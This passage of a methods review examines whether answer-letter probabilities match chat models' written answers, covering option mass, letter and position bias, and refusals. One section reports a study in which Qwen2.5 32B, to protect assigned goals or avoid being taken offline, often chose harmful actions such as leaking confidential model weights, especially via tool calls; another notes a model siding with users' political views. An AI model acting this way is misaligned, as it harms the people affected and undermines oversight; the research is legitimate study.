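All the models in these three studies date from 2023 or early 2024, and developers have since changed the training and style of chat models. Mismatch rates also differed within the Llama 2 family, where larger models had much lower rates than smaller ones. The 66.2% therefore shows that a large gap is possible, but it is not an estimate for any current model. Researchers should check for a gap in the model they use.

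Limited access to the probabilities may be one reason for the lack of replications. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of whether models can identify the moral of a fable, reports that token probabilities were available for GPT-4o but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. It compared the highest-probability option letter with the first token the model generated. That comparison can reveal the effect of random sampling, but it doesn't test whether a whole reply reaches the same answer.

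The closest recent evidence comes from *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied forecasts by models including three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model had to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly after seeing only a short note on the passage, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

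In one example, Qwen3 4B put almost all its probability on "A" at the first position, and about five parts in a trillion on the five numbers combined. Its full reply was "A" and then "50" on the next line, because it answered the quoted question before giving the forecast. Rescaling the five numbers' probabilities to add up to 100% would hide this and still give an ordinary-looking forecast.

The rescaled forecasts were no better than guessing. The researchers tested them by calculating the AUC, the chance that a forecast is higher for a question the reader got right than for one the reader got wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that the model would write one of the five numbers next, the average rose to 0.62.

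A low option mass doesn't always have this effect. Guo and colleagues also examined a software tool that asks a model whether its own answer to a question is true. On MMLU, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about one in ten billion or less, because the Qwen3 models were about to write an option letter instead. Comparing only these two words still gave an average AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on a set of trivia questions. A tiny option mass is therefore a reason to read the actual reply, but it doesn't prove that the ratio between the options is noise.

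### The written answer adds up every opening

The mismatch follows from the way a reply's probability depends on its first token. Let o be any first token the model might write. The probability that the finished reply gives answer a is

P(a) = Σ_o p(o) × P(a given o)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. "Sure" contributes to answer A if some replies that open with "Sure" go on to choose A, and so does "I" if some replies begin with "I would choose A".

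The option letters are a small part of this sum. Let M be the option mass and s(a) the option share of answer a. If a reply that opens with a letter always keeps to that letter, the sum becomes

P(a) = M × s(a) + (1 − M) × r(a)

Here r(a) is the fraction of all other replies that end in answer a. The first-token readout picks the answer with the highest s(a). It contains no information about r(a), which has most of the weight when the option mass is low.

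Suppose a question has the options A and C, and the model opens its reply with "C" 4% of the time, "A" 1%, "Sure" 35% and "I" 60%. Of the replies that open with "Sure", 80% end in A and 20% in C. Of those that open with "I", 90% refuse and 10% end in A. The table shows the products of these invented figures.

| First token | Probability | Ends in A | Ends in C | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
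| A | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Sure | 35% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| I | 60% | 6% | 0% | 54% |
| Total | 100% | 35% | 11% | 54% |

The first-token readout is C, with an option share of 4 / 5 = 80%. But only 11% of the written replies choose C, while 35% choose A and 54% refuse. Among the replies that take a position, 35 / 46, or 76%, choose A. The readout misses the refusals and reverses the preference in the replies that do answer.

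At temperature zero, the model would open with "I" and most likely refuse, and the refusal would count as a mismatch. At temperature 1, the model would choose A in about a third of its replies, and each of those would be a mismatch between two substantive answers. In the opinion study, a higher temperature lowered both the refusal rate and the mismatch rate, possibly because random sampling sometimes avoids an opening that leads to refusal.

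How far the two readings can differ depends on the option mass. Since r(a) must lie between 0 and 1,

M × s(a) ≤ P(a) ≤ M × s(a) + (1 − M)

In the example, the 80% share for C is compatible with anything from 4% to 99% of written replies choosing C. If the option mass were 95% and the share still 80%, the range would be 76% to 81%. If a single letter has a raw probability above 50%, most replies will open with that letter, so the readout is certain to match the most common written answer, provided the model doesn't open with one letter and then argue for another.

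Option mass varies widely even on harmless questions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a whole number and calculated the probability that they would reply with only a valid number. With a range of 30 numbers, this probability ran from 21% to nearly 100% in the chat-model conditions the paper kept for analysis. Below its cut-off, the probability went down to 0.2%. For Mistral 7B Instruct, it was under 0.01% even though the researchers had written the start of its reply.

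### Openers, copied examples and further training

Sometimes the answer letter isn't the first token because of formatting. The follow-up study found that Llama 2 always began with a token for a space, and that Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter came third. Reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma made the results slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers. Shifting by one or two positions also can't help when a model opens with something like "Sure! Based on the information provided in the question, I would answer", because the letter comes much later.

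Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, traced where the answer appears in longer replies. They asked Qwen3.5 9B factual questions and told it to respond in a complete sentence. At most positions in each of the 500 replies, the probability on the correct answer was close to zero. At the position where the model named its answer, it rose to an average of 0.92 in correct replies and 0.77 in incorrect ones. In the short replies they studied, the model named its answer at the first token. Asking for a full sentence is enough to move the informative position, and a researcher usually has to generate the reply to find it.

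Even at the right position, the most probable token may not belong to the most probable answer. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin one of its names had a total probability of about 50%, split among "Saint", "St" and "C". The first piece of a rival answer, "Mos", had 31%, more than any of the three. At temperature zero the model therefore began the rival answer, although adding up the variants would have favoured the cathedral. Opinions can also be worded in many ways, so a model can give "agree" the highest total probability and still write a different answer at temperature zero.

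Copied examples affect the letter probabilities more directly. A language model continues patterns in its prompt, so "Answer: C" makes another "C" more probable wherever an answer letter could come next. In the Llama 2 70B result, "C" was the most probable letter about 85% of the time. If it had also been the most probable of all tokens in those cases, a model at temperature zero would have opened its replies with "C", and most of the written answers would have been "C" too. They weren't, so the example probably raised "C" above the other letters while a different token remained the most probable overall.

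Further training can also put nearly all the probability on one first token. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured this on school-level maths problems. For each problem, they ranked first tokens by probability, made the model start with one of them, and let it finish the reply normally. These tokens were mostly words such as "First", "Let" and "To". In the table, rank 1 is the most probable first token.

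| Model | Probability of rank 1 | Correct after rank 1 | Correct after rank 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.653 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.974 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma 4 31B, chat version | 0.995 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

The chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its twentieth-choice opener a probability of about 0.0000003, roughly three million times less than its first choice, but its accuracy was nearly the same after both. Its strong preference for one opener thus had almost nothing to do with whether it would solve the problem. The base version spread its probability more evenly across openers, but its accuracy fell from 70.01% after its first choice to 55.30% after its twentieth.

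Kim and No suggest how reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can strengthen such a preference. The developer has the model write several solutions, scores them, and raises the probability of every token in the better ones, so the opener gets the same credit as the steps that solved the problem. The most common opener appears in the most solutions, so it has the most chances to be rewarded. They saw its probability climb steadily during such training, but their comparison of the two Gemma versions can't show which stage of training concentrated Gemma's distribution.

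If a chat model answering a contested question gave an opening token other than "A" or "B" a probability of 0.995, all the remaining tokens would share 0.5%. The odds between "A" and "B" would then apply to at most one reply in 200.

The maths result doesn't show how much an opinion depends on the opener, because a maths problem has one correct answer, which the model can work out after almost any first word. On a political question, "I" may lead mostly to refusals and "Sure" mostly to answers, as in the invented example. A researcher could estimate P(a given o) directly by applying Kim and No's method to opinion questions, forcing each common opener in turn and recording which position the reply takes.

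### A format in which the two agreed

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) found very close agreement between answer-token probabilities and what a model went on to do. The study gave Qwen2.5 32B Instruct goals that it could keep only by doing something harmful, combining 14 goals and 18 harms into 252 conflicts. In one, the model had to send confidential model weights to an outsider to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes.

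The test had two stages. In the first, the model chose between performing the harmful action and refusing it. The prompt ended with "Answer with a single letter. Final answer:", and the researchers used the logits of the two letters to calculate the harmful option's share of their combined probability. In the second, they placed a letter in the conversation as the model's answer, either sampled from that two-letter distribution or chosen by them. They then asked the model to act by choosing between a tool that carried out the harm and one that declined it.

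After an inserted harmful letter, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time. After an inserted refusal letter, it did so about 3% of the time. Two constants were therefore enough to predict the rate of harmful actions from w, the probability of drawing the harmful letter:

harmful action rate ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × w

If w is 50%, the formula gives a harmful action rate of about 51%.

The format explains most of this agreement. The researchers drew the answer from the two letters alone, which sets the option mass to 100%. No reply could open with "Sure" or "As an AI model", so the term (1 − M) × r(a) became zero. When the model then acted, its answer was already in its context, and the two tools corresponded exactly to the two letters. The instructions allowed it to reconsider, so the 98% shows that it rarely reversed an answer it had apparently already given. It doesn't show that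 letter probabilities predict a reply the model writes without having chosen a letter.

The agreement weakened when the researchers changed the form of the response. They turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and asked for the next step in three ways. A language model classified the written replies and the tool calls as harmful, refusing or neither.

| Form of the response | Harmful choices or actions |
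|---|---|
| Two option letters, read from the logits | 37.5% |
| One action described in words | 47.8% |
| One call to a tool from a list of five | 73.8% |

The model chose the harmful action more often in tool calls than in words because it refused less often. It refused in about 44% of its replies in words, but in only about 13% of its tool calls. The share of responses that neither refused nor chose the harmful action rose slightly, from about 8% to 13%.

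The disagreement is also much larger in some individual cases than on average. In the scenario about the model weights, the probability of the letter for the harmful action was below 0.1% in all ten versions of the prompt. But the model chose that action in all ten replies where it described its next step in words, and in all ten tool calls.

The wording of the prompts may have caused part of this reversal. The two-letter version described the action as a transfer of proprietary weights "to an unauthorized outside party". The version answered in words gave the same facts in the scenario but left the model to describe the action, and one of the model's replies simply proposed sending the files to the review panel's mailbox. To separate the effect of the response format from that of the description, a researcher would have to describe the action the same way in both prompts.

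## Does the favoured option reflect the issue or the way the question was put?

The favoured option usually reflects both the issue and the way the question was put, and a researcher can't separate the two with a single reading. Chat models tend to favour particular option letters, positions and answer words, whatever these stand for. This is called response-form bias, and it can account for most of an apparent lean. Llama 2 70B's preference for "C" after a prompt containing "Answer: C" is an extreme case, but models also favour some letters when the prompt contains no example.

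### Swapping the options

In the retirement example, "A" stood for agreement and was three times as probable as "B". The second row shows invented probabilities for the same question with the options swapped.

| Options | P("A") | P("B") | Share for agreement | Log-odds of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agree, B. Disagree | 0.012 | 0.004 | 75% | 1.10 |
| A. Disagree, B. Agree | 0.010 | 0.006 | 37.5% | −0.51 |

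The first reading suggests that the model favours a higher retirement age, and the second that it opposes one. "A" is ahead in both. If the pull toward "A" has the same strength in both orders, it raises the log-odds of agreement in the first row and lowers them by the same amount in the second:

stance + pull = 1.10

stance − pull = −0.51

Half the sum of the two readings gives the stance, and half their difference gives the pull:

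stance = (1.10 − 0.51) / 2 ≈ 0.29

pull toward "A" = (1.10 + 0.51) / 2 ≈ 0.80

A stance of 0.29 corresponds to a 57% share for agreement, so most of the original 75% lean came from the letter "A". Part of that effect may be a bias toward the first option listed, since "A" was always first.

The calculation depends on an assumption from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They treat the probability of a letter as the product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the option it labels, rescaled so that all the letters add up to 1:

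P(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P_content(option)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the two equations above. The assumption fails if the order of the options changes how their content affects the model's answer.

Many researchers average probabilities, rather than log-odds, over the different orders. In the example, this gives (75% + 37.5%) / 2, or about 56%, which is close to the 57% from averaging log-odds. But with the same stance and a pull of 4, the two shares would be 98.7% and 2.4%, which average to 50.5%, while averaging the log-odds would still give 57%. Averaging probabilities can therefore hide a weak stance when the pull is strong.

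The reading is easier to distort when the option mass is small. Suppose that 0.004 of the probability of "A" in the first row belongs to the ordinary word "A" at the start of a sentence. Removing it would lower the log-odds from 1.10 to 0.69. If the two letters had probabilities of 0.72 and 0.24, removing the same amount would lower the log-odds only from 1.10 to 1.09. The content of the options may also have little influence on answer tokens that the model is unlikely to write, as with the Qwen3 forecasts.

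A weak pull can also reverse the reading when a model is near indifference. With a pull of 0.80, the favoured option depends on the order whenever the stance alone would give a share between 31% and 69%. If the stance alone gave 98%, the two orders would give about 99% and 96%.

### Letter preferences on tests and surveys

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, including versions of Llama, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on three multiple-choice tests. On 1,000 MMLU questions arranged so that each letter was correct equally often, Llama 30B chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured "C", choosing it 32.3% of the time. On MMLU as a whole, moving every correct answer to "A" raised Llama 30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to "D" lowered it to 41.2%.

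To find out whether the letter or the position caused the bias, they measured how much the model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that "B" could label an option in any position, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. The letters therefore caused most of this model's bias. Telling it to consider the options fairly didn't help. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the tests, possibly because the models' letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

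Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and testing them all takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues used only four orders, moving each option along one place each time so that it appeared once under every letter. Their own method, PriDe, needs even less computation. It estimates the letter preference on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and uses that estimate to correct the rest.

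With survey questions, researchers look at what remains after they vary the order of the answers, rather than at accuracy. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave survey questions to base models from families including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. They randomised the position and letter of each answer, then added up the probability on each position and letter. Without a bias towards particular positions or letters, these totals would be equal, because an answer such as "female" would appear equally often in each place.

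They found that the models strongly favoured certain answer positions and letters. When they randomised the order of the options, the models' answers moved toward an even split. Even in the fixed order, the larger models often gave the options almost equal probability, regardless of how the US population answered. The apparent opinions or characteristics were therefore largely effects of the format. But these were base models, and further training may give a chat model more stable answers.

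Even probabilities may not be a reliable sign that a question is vulnerable to response-order effects. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports how a model's uncertainty correlated with the size of its response-order effect in nine models, most of them versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The correlation ranged from −0.85 to +0.37 and was most negative in the two models with the largest effects. A strong pull toward one letter or position may make a model look certain, since a model that always picks "A" has a very uneven distribution even if it is indifferent on the issue. Testing one order is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is near indifference.

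### Separating the word, the position, the label and the verdict

Swapping the options can show that the format affects the answer, but not which part of the format is responsible. A "yes" to the question "Do you approve?" is at once an affirmative verdict, a particular word and often the first option on the list. Huang (2026) varied these independently in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

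The study used twenty moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and harming one person to save others. It ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Most results come from 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two, which were about a vet.

Each dilemma came with a pair of questions that differed in one word, asking whether the model approved or opposed a course of action. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Huang's contrast for the pair is equivalent to

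contrast = P("yes" to approve) + P("yes" to oppose) − 1

It is 0 if the answers are consistent, +1 if the model always answers "yes" and −1 if it always answers "no". To divide the contrast into parts, Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no", and in another version replaced the two words with labels such as "A" and "B". The four components are:

| Component | Positive values are a pull toward |
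|---|---|
| Word | The answer "yes", wherever it appears |
| Position | The option printed first |
| Label | "A", whichever verdict it stands for |
| Verdict | The affirmative verdict, whatever its label or position |

The word and position components follow from the same arithmetic as the swap calculation. The contrast is word + position when "yes" comes first and word − position when "no" comes first. Half the sum of these two contrasts gives the word component, and half their difference gives the position component.

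These two orders can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative answer, because "yes" is always the affirmative answer. The version with letters separates them by using eight forms, which vary whether the question asks if the model approves or opposes, whether "A" means yes or no, and which answer comes first. The verdict component is the preference for the affirmative that remains after averaging over all eight.

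The table shows results for four models with and without reasoning. The contrast, word and position figures come from the yes/no questions, and the other two come from the version with "A" and "B".

| Model and reasoning setting | Contrast | Word | Position | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.40 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
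| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.32 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.04 | +0.22 |

Sonnet 4.5's contrast of −0.91 means that it answered "no" about 95% of the time across the approve and oppose questions when it did not reason and "yes" was printed first. Someone who asked only whether it approved would conclude that it rejected almost every proposed action, while someone who asked only whether it opposed them would conclude that it accepted almost every one. Its verdict component was close to zero, so it favoured the word "no" and the option printed last rather than rejection of the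 actions. The exact size of this effect is less certain, because Huang could decode only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no answers for this configuration.

GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its contrast of −0.08 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so it would pass a test that only compared approve with oppose. But in the version with letters, its verdict component was +0.42, so it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, whether the question asked if it approved or opposed. It also favoured the affirmative verdict with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2.

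But Luna's verdict component depends on how Huang reversed the question. In a follow-up, Huang replaced the whole question with one about the alternative action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict component fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero, while its word component went from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 therefore applies to one model and one kind of question, and researchers shouldn't subtract it from Luna's answers elsewhere.

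All 23 configurations had at least one component whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons and leaving out very small effects. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently less biased.

### Why the same bias can look large or small

A bias that decides the answer to a close question may have no visible effect on an easy one. Huang therefore also estimated each model's stance without a binary choice. Each model rated every course of action and its alternative on numerical scales, with 24 combinations of scale and wording. The stance θ is the difference between the two options' average ratings and ranges from −1 to +1. The ratings were fairly steady, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms.

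A formula then relates the stance to the binary answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of choosing the same course of action in two forms of the question. The format favours that action in the first form and its alternative in the second. Susceptibility, m, is how far the format shifts the model along the stance scale. Decisiveness is measured by s, and a smaller s means the model switches more sharply from one answer to the other. The table shows how much the same susceptibility, m = 0.1, can change the answers in different cases.

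| Stance θ | s | p₊ | p₋ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 points |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

On the log-odds scale, the formula becomes θ/s ± m/s, so the stance (0.29) and pull (0.80) from the swap calculation correspond to θ/s and m/s. The pull in the retirement example is almost three times as strong as the stance, but the two letters alone aren't enough to determine θ, m or s separately.

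A small contrast doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini had almost no word component, although 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close enough for the format to matter. Its estimated susceptibility was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). Gemini 3 Flash also had a small contrast, but according to the fit, this was because it had two opposing pulls and only three dilemmas close enough for them to affect the answer.

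Huang tested the formula by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's average biases on ten new dilemmas before decoding its yes/no answers. The predictions were −0.44 for the word component and −0.37 for position, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were much worse, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The old average would have predicted the position component better than the formula did. This is a reason not to use such a fit to correct the reading of a single contested question.

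### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced some biases much more than others. In Sonnet 4.5 it greatly reduced the word and position components, and in Opus 5 it brought all the components close to zero. In Sonnet 4.6 it almost eliminated the position component but left the word component about the same. Huang tested that model's maximum setting about two weeks after the others, so some of the change might be due to the delay. Luna's verdict component fell by nearly half while its yes/no contrast stayed almost constant, and a simple approve–oppose comparison would not show this improvement.

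The difference in the answers can also shrink without the pull in the log-odds getting weaker. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the susceptibility to the answer word from 0.42 to 0.17. But s also fell, from 0.375 to 0.14, so m/s hardly changed, from −1.11 to −1.21. The model had become more decisive, which left fewer dilemmas where the pull could change its answer. A probability reading might still show about the same pull toward "no", though the estimate with reasoning is imprecise.

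Models don't always reason when asked to. Sonnet 4.6 at its low setting produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of trials, and Luna at its low setting produced none in 60.5%. Researchers who compare settings should report how much reasoning each model did.

### From sampled choices to probabilities

Huang's main results come from answers sampled from hosted models at temperature 1. Huang did not read these models' answer-token probabilities, so the results don't directly show how biased those probabilities are.

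In a supplementary experiment on two open models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 30B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B, Huang compared the log-odds of the sampled answers with the log-odds from the logits at the answer position. If the two agree, the slope of the line relating them is 1. It was 1.00 for Nemotron and 1.11 for Qwen, so the answer frequencies closely followed the probabilities, and a bias in one should appear in the other.

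The experiment also shows that s is different from the sampling temperature. Both models had an s between 0.27 and 0.30 when answering directly, and reasoning roughly halved it without changing how the logits became answers.

Reading the probabilities directly removes random sampling variation, but the larger problem was variation between equivalent forms of the same question. For Qwen, the median spread within a single question form was zero, while the spread between equivalent forms was 0.345. A researcher could therefore measure a probability very precisely and still get a different result from an equivalent question.

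This agreement between samples and probabilities applies to forms where the model gave one of the requested answers. It doesn't extend to the retirement example, where the option mass was only 1.6%. The result also comes from only two models answering moral dilemmas, so a researcher would have to repeat the check for political questions.

### What balancing can and cannot remove

Averaging over both orders removes a constant pull toward a letter or position. It doesn't remove a tendency to agree, because "agree" keeps its meaning when it moves from "A" to "B". To measure this tendency, the researcher also has to reverse the statement.

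In the retirement example, the stance after swapping the letters was 0.29 in favour of agreement. Suppose the researcher also presents the statement "The government should keep the retirement age where it is", again in both orders, and gets 0.50 in favour of agreement. The model now agrees with both statements, and the same arithmetic gives

lean toward a higher age = (0.29 − 0.50) / 2 ≈ −0.10

pull toward agreeing = (0.29 + 0.50) / 2 ≈ 0.40

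The share for a higher retirement age is now 47%. The apparent support that remained after the letter swap came from a tendency to agree, and the four readings together show almost no lean.

But the two statements are not exact opposites. A model that favoured a lower retirement age could reject both without contradiction, but the calculation would count this as a tendency to disagree. Luna's results show how much the choice of opposite can matter, so a researcher should try more than one way of reversing the statement.

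Balancing also works less well if the pull toward a letter or phrase depends on the question. With "A" and "B", Huang found that this dependence was small, at most 0.12 on the scale used for the components. But when Haiku 4.5 had to answer "I do" or "I do not", its pull toward one of the phrases depended strongly on whether the question asked if it approved or opposed (an interaction of −0.45). A single correction for the phrase would then be wrong for both questions.

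A correction can also go out of date. Huang repeated some questions with Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks, under the same model name and with reasoning off. The model's measured position preference had weakened from −0.176 to −0.091, while its approve–oppose contrast was still −0.273. A researcher who returns to a hosted model later would need to measure its position preference again, even if the provider lists the model as unchanged.

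## Do the option probabilities mean anything when the model refuses?

The option probabilities may contain information about a preference, but nobody appears to have shown that they do so reliably on the contested questions chat models refuse. A researcher has to estimate both how likely the model is to refuse and which answer it favours when it doesn't. Knowing one helps little in estimating the other, since a model that refuses 99% of the time could give "A" three times the probability of "B" or give both the same probability.

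The option share covers only replies that open with a letter, so it doesn't directly measure what a model favours when it doesn't refuse. To measure that, a researcher needs the replies in which the model doesn't refuse, or evidence that the letters predict them.

### Estimating the probability of refusal

The probability of refusal, like that of any written answer, is a sum over every token that might open the reply, so estimating it requires sampling many complete replies. A quicker method is to read the probability of a token that usually begins a refusal. In *SDialog*, a paper on software for building and studying dialogue systems, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama 3 8B Instruct over harmful requests and, separately, over harmless ones. On harmful requests, "I" averaged 0.95, because the model's refusals typically open with phrases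 like "I cannot assist with that request". On harmless requests, the most probable token was "Here", at 0.26, so "I" can't have averaged more than that.

The difference is large, but it may not hold for opinion questions, where "I" can also begin "I agree" or "I would support it". If "I" has a probability of 0.90, and a third of the replies that start with it give an opinion while the rest refuse, they add 60 percentage points to the refusal rate rather than 90.

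In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used a longer phrase. They calculated the log-probability that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct would open its reply with "I can't", and compared it with the model's full replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The model refused 3,516 of the prompts. The phrase accounted for about 88% of these refusals, and the other 420 or so took another form. The log-probability ranked the prompts less well, with a refused prompt scoring higher than an answered one about 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.764).

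Taken literally, the absolute values would misleadingly suggest that the model almost never refuses. Habibi and colleagues used the model's internal features to predict the log-probability of a phrase that opens most refusals. The cut-off that best separated refused from answered harmful prompts was about −28, a probability below one in a trillion. They note that the values were low even for prompts the model refused. Such low values are hard to reconcile with how often the phrase opens refusals, so they may partly reflect how or where the team read the probability.

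Both shortcuts also miss hedges, since a balanced reply can open with almost any word. Classifying full replies avoids this problem, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as a refusal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* counts a reply as taking a position if it states a view as the model's own, so "I think both sides have real merit" is a position, while a reply that describes both sides without endorsing either is a refusal. Its refusal rates therefore include many hedges, and a narrower definition of refusal would give lower rates for the same replies.

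### Evidence that refusals conceal preferences

Refusal training could in principle make "A" and "B" less likely without changing the odds between them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. If they are right, a model that refuses a contested question could still retain much of what it learned about it before safety training.

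But the first-token readout uses the position that such training changes most. The odds between the two letters stay the same there only if training moves both logits by the same amount, and it may not.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, looked for preferences inside models that declined to answer. They worked with hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token before it produces any logits. They asked models which of two harmless words was more positive, such as "sad" or "happy", and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of the two words:

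log-odds of preferring a to b = θ · (h_a − h_b)

Here h_a and h_b are the hidden states of the two words, and θ is a list of weights the probe learns. The researchers then applied the same weights to contested pairs, such as Italy and Ethiopia, and counted how often the probe favoured each group. If the hidden states contained no preference, the probe would favour each group about half the time.

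On harmless pairs, the probe for Mistral 7B picked the right word about 94% of the time for emotions and actions and 79% for numbers, averaged over the model's layers. On contested pairs, the probe favoured Europe over Africa, Christianity over Judaism and left-wing over right-wing politics, even though Mistral declined to answer. Across the models they tested, Tang and colleagues found broadly similar preferences for Western over Eastern countries and for left-wing over right-wing ideologies.

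These results suggest that a model can learn to refuse without losing such associations. But a link between left-wing terms and positive words isn't a position on the retirement age. Tang and colleagues also couldn't check the probe against Mistral's answers on the contested pairs, because it gave none. Their probe worked best in the middle layers, so it doesn't show whether the preference affects the answer-token probabilities.

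More recent evidence comes from written replies. In the 2026 audit's conversations about abortion, a user revealed their political views over several messages before asking whether abortion should be legal. Two language models scored each reply from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). By the user's last statement of their views, DeepSeek V4 Flash's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. When users then asked the question, the model refused about three-quarters of the time.

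Those refusals concealed a tendency to side with the user, which the earlier replies had already shown. This tendency isn't a lean, because it changes with the user's views. Answer-token probabilities might well do the same, so a reading taken after such a conversation may reflect the user's views more than the model's. The audit describes this part of its analysis as exploratory.

### Reasons to doubt the remaining odds

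When a model is about to refuse, the relative probabilities of "A" and "B" have almost no effect on what it writes. Further training may therefore have done little to make them meaningful, and a bias toward one letter could easily determine which is more probable.

The opinion study by Wang and colleagues has indirect evidence of this. Llama 2 7B, which refused most often, also had the least stable first-token readout when they shuffled the options. Under their least strict instruction, its entropy was 1.19, compared with 0.62 for Llama 2 70B. But the entropies cover all questions, refused or answered, and the 7B model's smaller size could explain both its refusals and its instability. Comparing refused with answered questions within one model would be a better test.

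A researcher could instead ignore the refusals and study only the answers the model gives, but those answers may not be representative. In the audit, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to other users who had revealed their views. Of the 65 positions it took across all users who had revealed their views, 48 were with strongly conservative users, so an average of the 65 would mostly describe how Claude answers that group.

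The same can happen across questions. A model might answer mild questions about immigration but refuse the most divisive ones, and its answers to the mild questions wouldn't necessarily show which side it favours on the divisive ones.

### Testing the odds on refused questions

Some refused questions have a known answer, so a researcher can check whether the option probabilities favor it. Wang and colleagues found such a case in the "moral scenarios" section of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Each question in that section describes two actions and asks which of them, if any, are clearly wrong by ordinary standards. Llama 2 7B refused every question in its written replies, but the first-token readout still produced a letter for each one.

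Wang and colleagues report a large gap between the two methods on this section. That doesn't show that the letters were informative, because random letters would score 25%, already far above zero. The paper's main text doesn't give first-token accuracy for this section alone, so we can't tell from the published comparison whether the letters were informative.

The test itself would be simple to run. The section has 895 questions, so the standard error of a chance score is

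√(0.25 × 0.75 / 895) ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4 percentage points

A score of 30% would be clear evidence that the odds contain some information, while 26% would be consistent with guessing. The researcher should also arrange the options so that each letter is correct equally often. Otherwise, a model that favours one letter could score above or below 25% without using the content of the questions.

A high score would show that the odds can contain information when the model refuses, but only for questions on which most people agree. Guo and colleagues found useful information in the odds between extremely improbable words, but their models were about to write an option letter rather than refuse.

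Contested questions have no correct answer, but a researcher can swap the options on each refused question and measure how often the same answer stays ahead. If a preference for one letter determines every reading, the favoured answer changes with every swap and the share is 0%. If the two readings are unrelated, the share is about 50%. A share close to 100% would show a stable preference for particular answers, but a tendency to agree could also produce it, so the researcher needs to reverse the statements too. The researcher could then compare the result with the share for questions the model answers.

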